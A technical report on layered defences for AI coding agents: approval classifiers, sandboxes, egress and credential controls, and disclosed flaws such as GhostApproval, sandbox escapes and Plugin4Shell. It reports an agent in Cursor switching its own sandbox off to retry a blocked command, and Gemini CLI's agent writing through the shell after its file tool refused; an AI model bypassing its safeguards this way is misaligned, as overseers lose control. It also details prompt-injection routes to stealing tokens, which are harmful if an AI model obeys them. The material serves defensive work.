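Using predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than using observed effects, but the model was so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless tools. It could approve those tools when given their real effects. The researchers tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so its figure does not measure Anthropic's product as users run it. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

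The benefit was smaller on SABER, a more varied benchmark of 682 tasks. Without any approver, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. With the report from the trial run, a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

More context did not always help the approver. When it received only the command and the report of its effects, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked none of the twins. When it also received the whole conversation, harm rose to 7.8%. This may be because destroying a protected file was wrong in every task. In ordinary work, the approver needs the user's request to tell whether a deletion is intended.

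Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper. Such an attacker could write code that runs harmlessly during the trial run and does damage later, or split a harmful change into steps that look harmless individually. A setup step like the one in the 0DIN demonstration could not fetch anything with the network disconnected, so the report would show the attempt to connect but not what the outside content would have done. Many legitimate setup steps also need a connection.

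Caper also runs every command before anyone has approved it, so its safety depends on the container. Restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files, but it can't undo a command that has already sent a deployment token off the machine.

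## Protecting the runtime: limiting what an allowed action can reach

If the defences in the model and the agent loop both fail, the outcome depends on the runtime. For example, the model might treat a stranger's comment as a project rule, and the approval step might then allow a command that reads the deployment token and sends it to an outside address. Whether the token leaks would depend on which files the command can open, where it can connect, and whether the token is in the runtime.

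NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the chipmaker's AI Red Team published in January 2026, recommends enforcing these limits in the operating system, because the harness has no view of the processes that a permitted tool starts. (A red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses.)

### Four kinds of barrier

The lightest barrier is a set of operating-system restrictions on an ordinary process. The harness applies them before it runs a command, and any process the command starts inherits them. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, agents commonly use bubblewrap, which limits the files and network a process can see. They often add seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The restricted process shares the kernel with everything else on the machine,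 so a flaw in the kernel can let the process escape the restrictions.

A container gives a process its own network settings and its own file tree, built from a prepared image, but it shares the host's kernel. Its main advantage is that it starts without the developer's files, because it holds only what somebody put in the image or mounted (connected from the host). Mounting too much can undo this. The worst case is mounting the socket that controls Docker, a popular container system, because, as Anthropic warns, access to that socket effectively gives access to the host.

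A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine, and must exploit another flaw in the virtualisation software to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends this separation because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, which lets an attacker target the kernel directly. It treats gVisor as a middle option between containers and virtual machines, because gVisor handles most of a container's requests in a separate program instead of passing them to the host's kernel.

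Running the agent on a remote disposable machine moves the work off the developer's computer. Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all offer a hosted environment like this, and GitHub describes Copilot's as fully isolated and ephemeral. Code that breaks out of the hosted environment reaches the provider's infrastructure, so the provider has to contain it.

| Barrier | What it shares with the developer's machine | Start-up cost | Main inconvenience |
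|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and often most readable files | Almost none | Some tools fail inside the sandbox |
| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | Usually small once the image exists | Somebody has to build and maintain the image |
| MicroVM | The hardware, the virtualisation software and any synced folders | Usually higher, because a kernel has to boot | Extra memory, and a separate set of tools |
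| Remote disposable machine | Only the repository, settings and credentials sent to it | Usually the highest, because the service has to fetch the project and install its dependencies | No direct access to local files or databases |

NVIDIA notes that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model, so differences in speed are often a minor concern. Setting up the environment takes more of the developer's time. Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for process restrictions on macOS, low on Linux and medium for a container that holds the whole development environment.

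A stronger barrier doesn't protect the files and credentials already inside it. If a microVM holds the deployment token and can connect anywhere, an attacker can steal the token as easily as from an unprotected laptop, without exploiting a kernel flaw. The limits on files, network and credentials therefore matter with every kind of barrier.

### What the NVIDIA AI Red Team recommends

The red team considers some of its controls mandatory and recommends the others. The "workspace" is the folder where the agent is working.

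| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Otherwise an attacker can take data out or control the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files there run automatically later, outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
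| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Such reads expose credentials and help an attacker explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor, including hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts | Recommended | A sandbox around shell commands alone leaves other ways to run code |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel exposes the host |
| Ask the user again for every exception | Recommended | A stored approval also covers a later attack |
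| Supply only the secrets that the current task needs | Recommended | An attacker who controls the agent can then use only those |
| Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code, credentials and private files build up in it |

The team based these choices on its experience of attacking agents, and the guidance gives no success rates. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later post by the same team, reports that where egress control was strict, the testers could not connect directly to the machine. They had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The post also recommends allowing package installation only from validated repositories.

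Asking about every exception could bring back approval fatigue, so NVIDIA arranges the controls in tiers. The organisation forbids access to the most sensitive files, and no user can approve an exception. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, apart from configuration files. It can also perform a short list of specific operations that the work requires. Only the remaining requests go to the user, and this last tier is useful only if there are very few of them.

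The guidance also says that operating-system limits should make command deny lists redundant. That is reasonable for harm outside the project. But a command that deletes the project's own source code stays within all three mandatory limits, so rules about commands are still worth having.

### File limits

Write limits are necessary because a file can cause harm after the command that wrote it has finished. A shell runs certain start-up files whenever the developer opens a terminal, so a sandboxed command could add code to one of them that later runs with the developer's full authority. NVIDIA also mentions settings that control where Git sends data, and folders where a fake copy of a common program could run instead of the real one.

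The workspace has to stay writable, but it also contains files that control the agent. A malicious hook among these files can run outside the sandbox, and if it gets into the repository, it can affect everyone who clones the project. NVIDIA therefore wants only the user to edit these files, by hand, and the agent to be blocked from changing them even with the user's approval.

Claude Code's sandbox comes close to this for its own settings, hooks, skills and MCP configuration. According to Anthropic, no permission rule can lift the protection, although a user can turn off file limits altogether. One drawback is that an ordinary Git merge can fail when it needs to replace a protected file.

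Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders in the workspace read-only by default. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, protects its settings and the project's Git hooks, but its *sandbox.json reference* lists Cursor's folders of rules, skills, commands and subagents as writable.

None of the three products' lists of protected paths includes an instruction file such as AGENTS.md in the project's top folder. This may be deliberate, since developers often ask agents to write these files, but it lets a sandboxed command plant a false project rule for later sessions. A team that wants NVIDIA's third control in full therefore has to check which files its product leaves writable.

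Write limits also do not stop an agent from changing the tests and build scripts. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or users may later run such files outside the sandbox.

Read limits are often weaker. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Cursor's default also allows reads outside the workspace, including the folder that usually holds a developer's keys for logging in to other machines. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a stricter mode, added on 1 October 2026, that confines sandboxed commands to the workspace, an allow list and the system files that common tools need. Codex's permission profiles can deny reads of chosen files, such as the `.env` files where projects often keep passwords.

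NVIDIA classes read limits as recommended, but it is safer to treat a block on reading credential files as mandatory too. Egress control usually has exceptions, so a command may be able to send out what it reads. NVIDIA's ranking would be sensible if egress control were complete.

### Egress control

The usual way to limit connections by domain is to remove direct access to the network. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command runs in a separate network space whose only way out is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections. The proxy checks the requested domain against a list of allowed domains. If the domain isn't listed, the proxy either refuses the connection or leaves the decision to the user or the approval classifier, depending on the settings. Programs that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect at all.

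The proxy normally sees the destination name that the command supplies, but not the encrypted contents. Some hosting services serve many sites through the same addresses, so a command may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one, a technique called domain fronting. For anyone who needs a stronger guarantee, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Such a proxy can also read every password that passes through it, so it needs careful protection.

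Looking up a domain name can also leak data, because the lookup may reach a server the attacker runs. NVIDIA recommends allowing only trusted resolvers, the servers that translate names into addresses. This helps only if the resolver refuses unapproved names, since an ordinary resolver would pass the lookup on. Docker's *Default security posture* describes such a resolver, which applies the sandbox's network policy to every lookup.

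A hostile domain may also use DNS rebinding, resolving to a public address when the proxy checks it and to an internal one when the command connects. Codex's proxy tests for this, but OpenAI says the test cannot eliminate the risk and recommends another control at a lower network layer. Internal addresses matter because, on many cloud machines, one of them supplies credentials to local processes. Cursor blocks that address by default.

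A product described as a sandbox may not limit network access. The Copilot sandbox, for example, allows outbound access by default, according to VS Code.

File limits and egress control also depend on each other. Without egress control, a command can send out any file it can read. Anthropic points out that without file limits, a compromised agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access, for instance by changing a file that another program later runs.

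### Three ways to handle credentials

Developers often give a program its secrets through environment variables, which keeps them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the team's own code runs in the environment, but insecure when an agent can run commands there, because any command can print the variables it inherits. Claude Code can remove named variables before running each sandboxed command, but it has no built-in list of credentials to remove, so the developer has to know which variables contain them.

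Egress control doesn't make such a secret safe. When the red team could not open a direct connection, it could often still get credentials out through the agent's chat replies. A coding agent could similarly leak a secret in a patch or a pull request comment.

A short-lived, narrowly scoped token limits the damage from theft, because an attacker can use it only until it expires and only for the operations it permits. A token broker service can issue one for a single task, and the team revokes it when the task ends. The narrow scope matters more than the short lifetime, because an automated attack may need only a few seconds. For example, OpenAI documents a key that can connect an agent's execution environment to the company's service but can't authorise any other action through its API.

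The last option keeps the real secret outside the sandbox. Claude Code calls its version masking. Sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder, so printing or logging the variable doesn't expose the secret. When a command sends a request to a permitted host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token, and the machine receives only credentials limited to repository access.

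A proxy of this kind prevents the theft of a secret but not its misuse. If the agent is allowed to push code through the proxy, a planted instruction can lead it to push harmful code, and the proxy will supply the real token. The agent is still a confused deputy, so the hidden token also needs a narrow scope.

Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. Unless the developer names the hosts that should receive a secret, the proxy will supply it to every allowed domain that a command sends the placeholder to.

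For a task that doesn't need the credential, such as repairing a failing test, the developer can leave it out and avoid the choice.

### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

The products' own documentation describes quite different starting points:

| | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Cursor, in its recommended mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on at the start? | Yes | No | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it |
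| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | The same | The same |
| What can they connect to? | Nothing | Nothing until someone approves a domain | A built-in list of nearly 100 domains and patterns |
| Does it cover the processes they start? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What has separate controls or none? | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP and web-fetch calls, which go to an approval classifier unless already allowed |
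| What if the sandbox can't work? | On macOS, Codex refuses to run the command | Commands run without a sandbox | Cursor asks for approval |

The last row's entry for Cursor comes from *Terminal*, an older Cursor page that describes Linux machines whose kernel lacks the necessary features. Claude Code's behaviour when the sandbox cannot start is the least safe of the three, because a developer may believe that the sandbox is on when a missing package has kept it off. A setting, which an organisation can enforce, makes Claude Code exit instead.

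Each product also lets some commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes Codex rules that allow this for chosen commands, and according to the older page, Cursor allows it for commands on the user's allow list. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt.

In the failing test example, the developer may have allowed the test command months ago to avoid interruptions. If a planted test fails because the sandbox blocked its connection, the agent can run it again with the developer's full access, without anyone's approval. Anthropic provides a strict mode that prevents these retries.

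To cover Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers as well, a developer can run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. In the sandbox runtime, Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder. A harmful session could change the files from which it loads hooks and permission rules, and so affect the next launch outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends blocking writes to those files and, after an unattended run, checking the files that were left writable.

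### The failing test under three settings

The command that steals the deployment token can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the setting.

Without a sandbox, the command runs with the developer's ambient authority. It can find the token in a file or an environment variable and send it anywhere. It can also copy the developer's other keys and change a start-up file so that harmful code runs again later. Afterwards, the developer would have to replace every credential the account could read, not just the deployment token, and check the machine for changes.

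With file limits only, the command can't change the start-up file. If the limits cover only writing, it can still read the token and send it. Blocking reads of the token's file stops the theft only if no copy exists elsewhere, and file limits can't protect a copy in an environment variable. The open network also lets the command send out the project's source code or give the attacker a live connection to the sandbox.

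If the runtime limits file access and egress and contains no token, the command has no token to steal, and its connection to the stranger's address fails. These protections work even if the model and the approval step were both wrong. The command can still read the project, which may contain private code or a forgotten password.

That material can leave through an allowed destination, because a reputable service can receive data for people other than its owner and the developer. Cursor's built-in list includes `github.com`, and Cursor checks only the domain, so it can't distinguish the project's repository from one that the stranger controls. The list also includes a pattern for Google's cloud services, where the stranger could rent storage. Removing the developer's login for such a service may not prevent an upload, because the planted instruction could supply access to the stranger's account.

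A shorter list reduces this risk. A proxy that inspects whole requests can also permit downloads from a package registry while refusing uploads, or permit one repository and refuse the rest. For a test repair, it is often simpler to install the dependencies first and then disconnect the network before the agent starts work. Codex's cloud version does this by default, but it blocks any repair that needs a new package. Tools outside the sandbox need the same network limits, since an MCP server with its own connection could still send out the project's code.

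## Why one hardened layer is not enough

Securing only one layer often fails, because a layer usually depends on assumptions that hold only if another layer works, and because a single weakness can defeat several layers at once. A team with little time might take this approach by running the agent in a strict sandbox and approving whatever it proposes. Three disclosures from July to September 2026 show how a layer's assumptions break.

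### GhostApproval: a prompt that named the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in six coding assistants. It involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect any program opening them to another file. Wiz built a repository in which an apparent project settings file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine, such as the one that controls who may log in remotely. The setup notes included an instruction to add a line to the settings file. When the developer asked the agent to follow the notes, the approval prompt named the settings file, but the edit changed the sensitive file.

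The failed assumption was that the prompt named the file that would change. The tools could confirm this only by checking the file system, and they did not do so before asking.

Claude Code's model identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the prompt still showed the developer only the harmless name. A runtime limit on writes outside the project would have stopped the edit regardless of what the prompt showed. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't impose that limit here because it covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools.

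Some of the other products gave the developer no real choice. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer wrote the change to disk before offering to undo it, and Augment showed no dialog at all. Wiz recommends that tools find the real target before they display a prompt, warn clearly if the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports no sign of real attacks.

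Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then approved the edit. GitHub has a similar rule for Copilot, which treats the outcome of a change as the result of the user's decision if the user reviewed and accepted it. This is reasonable when the prompt is accurate, but a developer who agreed only to change a settings file has not consented to letting a stranger log in.

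Current versions of Claude Code do warn about such links. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning shipped on 5 February in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. Wiz's table of findings lists the later version 2.1.42, so it is unclear why its researchers saw a prompt without the warning.

### The Week of Sandbox Escapes: trusted programs outside the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings by the security company Pillar in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on that file.

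For example, a Python project often has a folder with its own interpreter. In Cursor, the agent could change that interpreter, and the editor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, then executed it while looking for available interpreters. In Antigravity, the agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran automatically.

Confining an agent to the project folder keeps it from affecting the rest of the machine only if every program outside the sandbox treats the project's files as data. The sandbox's designers assumed that confinement was enough, but developers' tools have long treated some of these files as instructions for building, testing and launching software, on the assumption that a person wrote and reviewed them.

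Claude Code's auto mode relies on the same assumption when it leaves edits to project files for the developer to inspect later. The inspection comes too late if another program runs a file as soon as the agent writes it.

A list of protected paths helps only if it is complete. Cursor protected Git's folder by its usual name, but Git can keep the same data in a folder with a different name. The program that trusts an agent's files can also be another agent. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that when several stages of a Codex workflow share a workspace, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote as trusted context.

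The remaining findings were more direct. Codex approved a Git command because its name suggested it was read-only, although some of its options do more than read. Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent could reach the socket that controls Docker and have Docker do what the sandbox forbade.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's restrictions where possible, and requiring approval when the agent creates or changes a file that can trigger execution. They also recommend that tools record whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the vendors' fixes support most of the individual findings.

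Google accepted both Antigravity reports but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, partly because the user has to trust a malicious repository. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar replied that this is the everyday risk these agents introduce.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A plugin is a package that adds skills or tools to an agent. Marketplaces pin each plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the code identified by a 40-character hash. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin.

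The plugin's reviewers assumed the agent would install the code they had read. The agent relied on Git to interpret the pin in only one way. The sandbox may not limit the damage, because plugins can contain hooks and MCP servers that run outside it. AIR says a plugin inherits the permissions of the employee who runs the agent.

The attack needed no action from the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. An update could therefore replace a plugin that somebody had reviewed and installed months earlier.

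Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line that compares the code actually present with the pin and stops if they differ. This check has to be in the agent because the agent interprets the pin. GitHub told the researchers that its platform forbids names that imitate a commit hash, but they replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

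AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter, and says customers who use them were not affected. It found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June.

The table gives the vendors' responses to all three disclosures, with a dash where a disclosure did not name the product:

| Product | GhostApproval | Pillar's findings | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Report rejected; current versions warn | – | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
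| Codex | – | Listed by Pillar as fixed | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed in 3.0 | Listed by Pillar as fixed | – |
| GitHub Copilot | – | – | No fix by 21 September |
| Gemini CLI | – | Listed by Pillar as fixed | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed | Both reports accepted but downgraded | – |
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed | – | – |
| Augment and Windsurf | Acknowledged; no fix by 8 July | – | – |

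### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

An attack has to get past every layer to succeed, so adding layers can stop more attacks. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 10 out of 10,000 attacks.

Now suppose that 5% of all attacks defeat every layer. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results as before. Let *m* be each layer's miss rate, *c* the share of attacks that defeat every layer, and *n* the number of layers. If the remaining misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

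*c* + (1 − *c*) × ((*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*))^*n*.

With *m* = 10%, *c* = 5% and *n* = 3, this comes to about 5.0%. About 501 of the 10,000 attacks succeed, fifty times as many as before, and all but one or two of them exploit the shared weakness.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would stop only about one more attack, while halving the shared weakness to 2.5% would stop about 247 more. Reliability engineers describe such a weakness by its beta factor. In this example, the beta factor is the share of one layer's failures that also defeat the others, which is one half.

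### How far real checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. They both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Adding a third Claude judge reduced the number missed by all of them only to 26.

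The fixed rules missed 13.4% on their own, more than either of those judges. But the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers,

*n*_eff = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*),

where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The formula gives the number of independent layers that would let through as many attacks. The two Claude judges are worth 1.32 layers, and the three layers in the worked example are worth 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.8 and 2.1.

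Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth under the stricter way of counting misses. But when combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules caught nothing that the original rules and the same judges had missed.

These figures have several limits. No attacker adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure cases that they weren't designed for. Yang's data showed no link between the rules and the judges, but it couldn't establish that they are independent.

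The number of missed actions also depends on what happens when a check refers an action to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. The four judges together missed 5 actions if a referral counts as stopping the action, and 19 if nobody reviews the referrals. Adding the rules reduced the number missed to 2 in both cases.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment with seven safeguards against jailbreaks. Estimates of how often the safeguards would fail together, based on testing them one at a time, were too low in every comparison with enough data to tell. Much of the overlap in failures among some of the safeguards disappeared once the analysis accounted for how hard it was to get each harmful response from the undefended model. Layers can therefore fail together without sharing any component, because the same attacks are hard for all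 of them to stop.

### Likely common causes in a coding agent

One likely reason for two layers to fail together is that they use models from the same family. If the agent mistakes a stranger's comment for a project rule, an approval classifier built on a related model may make the same mistake and approve the resulting action. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on general benchmarks. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points in a set of 349 models and 2 points in a set of 71. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so upgrading both the agent's model and the classifier's could increase the overlap even as each makes fewer mistakes.

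Choosing a classifier from another company may help a little. In Yang's tests, pairs that included a DeepSeek judge gave 1.31 to 1.43 effective layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. Pairing a model with a fixed rule or a network limit works better, provided that the rule or limit covers the harm in question.

Two checks can also fail together because they read the same attacker-written text. In the AI Now Institute's July demonstration, described in Infosecurity Magazine, text in a hostile code library misled both the agent and the automatic check on its commands. The remedy is to give the check some information the attacker didn't write, such as the file's real path or the user's original request.

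The most serious common cause is an agent that can change its own protections, because one successful attack can then remove several layers. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports a test by Forever Security in which a web page contained a hidden command for Cursor's agent. The user approved the command with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since patched the flaw. A sandbox that the agent can switch off is not an independent layer, so the agent's processes should have no way to change the sandbox's settings.

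The prompt that asks whether to trust a project can also be a common cause. One click may load the project's instructions, hooks and settings, and vendors may then treat any resulting harm as the user's responsibility. Forever also reported that a file in a malicious project, opened in the browser built into Claude Desktop or VS Code, could read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined those reports, citing the trust prompt, although Anthropic accepted a report from Noma Security that arrived a day after Forever's. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman objected that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project.

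### When a single strict layer is enough

One layer can be enough to prevent a narrow harm. Suppose the agent repairs the failing test in a public project, on a machine with no secrets and no network connection. An attacker then has no secrets to steal and no way to send data out. The runtime's miss rate for data theft is zero, so the joint miss rate for that harm is also zero, whatever the other layers miss.

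More checks against theft would then add only cost and false alarms. False alarms accumulate because any one check can block legitimate work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* estimated from separate tests that the seven safeguards combined would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but they refused 83% when run together.

The argument depends on both conditions, and "no network" is harder to achieve than it sounds. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the GitHub workflow that Anthropic runs on its own Claude Code repository. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic patched each route he reported, but in the final round he still recovered secrets without any outbound connection to an attacker. Blocking the network would not have prevented this, so the secrets themselves should have been kept out of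 the workflow.

Removing secrets also helps when the checks on commands are weak. The security company Adversa AI tested 11 open-source agents and found that rewording a dangerous shell command could get it past the safeguards of 10 of them. As a temporary measure, it suggested running the agent with a substitute home folder. According to Mynavi News' *AIコーディングエージェントに脆弱性、Bashを悪用し開発環境を侵害* (2026), this doesn't prevent the attack but probably stops the developer's keys from leaking. The real keys are still on the machine, so a separate machine that never held them is a stricter barrier.

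Even that machine protects only against theft, not against harmful code in the patch.

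## Choosing and combining the layers for a given job

The same agent may repair a test on a developer's laptop in the afternoon and in an unattended build job at night. At night there is nobody to answer a permission prompt, and different people can reach the agent's inputs, so one set of controls won't suit both jobs. The order of decisions can stay the same:

1. Remove the powers that the task doesn't need, such as a deployment token on the machine where the agent repairs tests.
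2. Set runtime limits on the files, network and processes that remain.
3. Write permission rules for actions that should always run or never run.
4. Send doubtful actions to a person or an approval classifier.
5. Plan how to notice a failure and recover from it.

Each step reduces the work left for the next. If the token isn't on the machine, no rule has to protect it and nobody has to judge a command that would access it. If a team starts with step 4, a tired reviewer has to decide every case that the earlier steps would have handled.

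Permission rules are still necessary after the first two steps, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). For example, a token that can comment on issues can also post a private file as a comment.

At step 4, the team also needs to know what happens when the reviewing model fails. Li and colleagues tested the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex CLI by replaying five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

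*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that combine the layers in roughly this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let Claude Code's classifier judge the rest. Gusto, a business software company, sends MCP traffic through a proxy that first narrows the agent's permissions. One Gusto engineer still checks each call by hand when a session can change production systems. Gusto found that the classifier had refused something in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May, though that doesn't show how many of the refusals were right. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are useful examples of settings but weak evidence of safety.

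### Powers that should not meet: the Rule of Two

Several powers that are each acceptable can be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test for such combinations, based on three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a job needs all three, the agent should be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. The count restarts with each new session, meaning a fresh context window.

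The deployment token can be stolen only because the stranger's comment reaches the agent (A), the agent can read the token (B), and it can connect to an outside address (C). Removing any one of these stops the theft. Meta's rule builds on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The trifecta covers only data theft, while C in Meta's rule also covers harmful changes.

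The rule is stricter for coding agents than it first appears. Meta's diagram lists source code as sensitive, and an agent has to change files to repair a test. An agent working on a private project therefore has properties B and C from the start, and reading a single comment from an outsider gives it all three.

Meta suggests that an internal coding agent could keep B and C if the harness filtered the agent's inputs by author and a person reviewed anything wrongly held back. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blogger's commentary, doubts that this is practical because most commits carry no signature proving who made them. Even a signed commit can contain text that its author copied from a stranger.

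Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is reliable. However, he objected to the original diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write and communicate only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

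Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes B harder to judge. A public repository contains no secret code, but thousands of people may install software built from it. If the agent's patches go into a release without review, the agent has access to a sensitive system.

A session can also switch from one pair to another. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Untrusted text from the internet is still in its context, so the agent should also lose the ability to change those systems. Otherwise, an attacker could cause damage there.

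mbgsec asks whether the agent's own internal state counts under C. It should, because a false project rule saved in one session can reach a later one that has access to private systems, even if each session passes the test alone. The count therefore has to follow notes and files from one session to the next. Meta itself presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may confirm a prompt blindly.

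### Ring-0 by Default: protections missing inside the agent

To carry out these decisions, a team needs a product with checks in the right places. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al., October 2026) examines this by comparing agents with operating systems, which also run processes, manage files, load extensions and save state. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, which an operating system reserves for its own core.

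One study took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for their equivalents in coding agents. Only 11 work in essentially the same way, and the study found no equivalent for 65. Another 26 exist but offer weak protection, because they depend on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 14 behave differently from their operating-system counterparts. For example, resuming a session restores its text but not its full state.

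Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as limits on memory and token use, and transactions, which complete a group of changes or undo them all. A sandbox doesn't supply these. It limits the agent as a whole, but inside it the developer's request and the stranger's comment can still lead to actions with the same authority.

The count weights a missing debugger and a missing audit log equally, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a score. It is also based mostly on documentation and design, since the researchers tested only 25 of the mechanisms. Those tests confirmed 16 verdicts, refined 7 and changed 2.

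One test shows why runtime limits come before permission rules. With permission checks turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused.

### ActiveSecHarness: authority that the model cannot define

ActiveSecHarness, which Hegelich and colleagues presented in November 2026, puts fixed checks between the model and everything it can affect. Its principle is that "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority." The model can propose any action, but ordinary code allows or blocks it using permission tokens, labels and a record of shared files.

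A permission token lists the tools, folders, programs and network destinations that an agent may use, with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. An agent that hands work to a subagent can pass on only the same permissions or fewer:

scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent).

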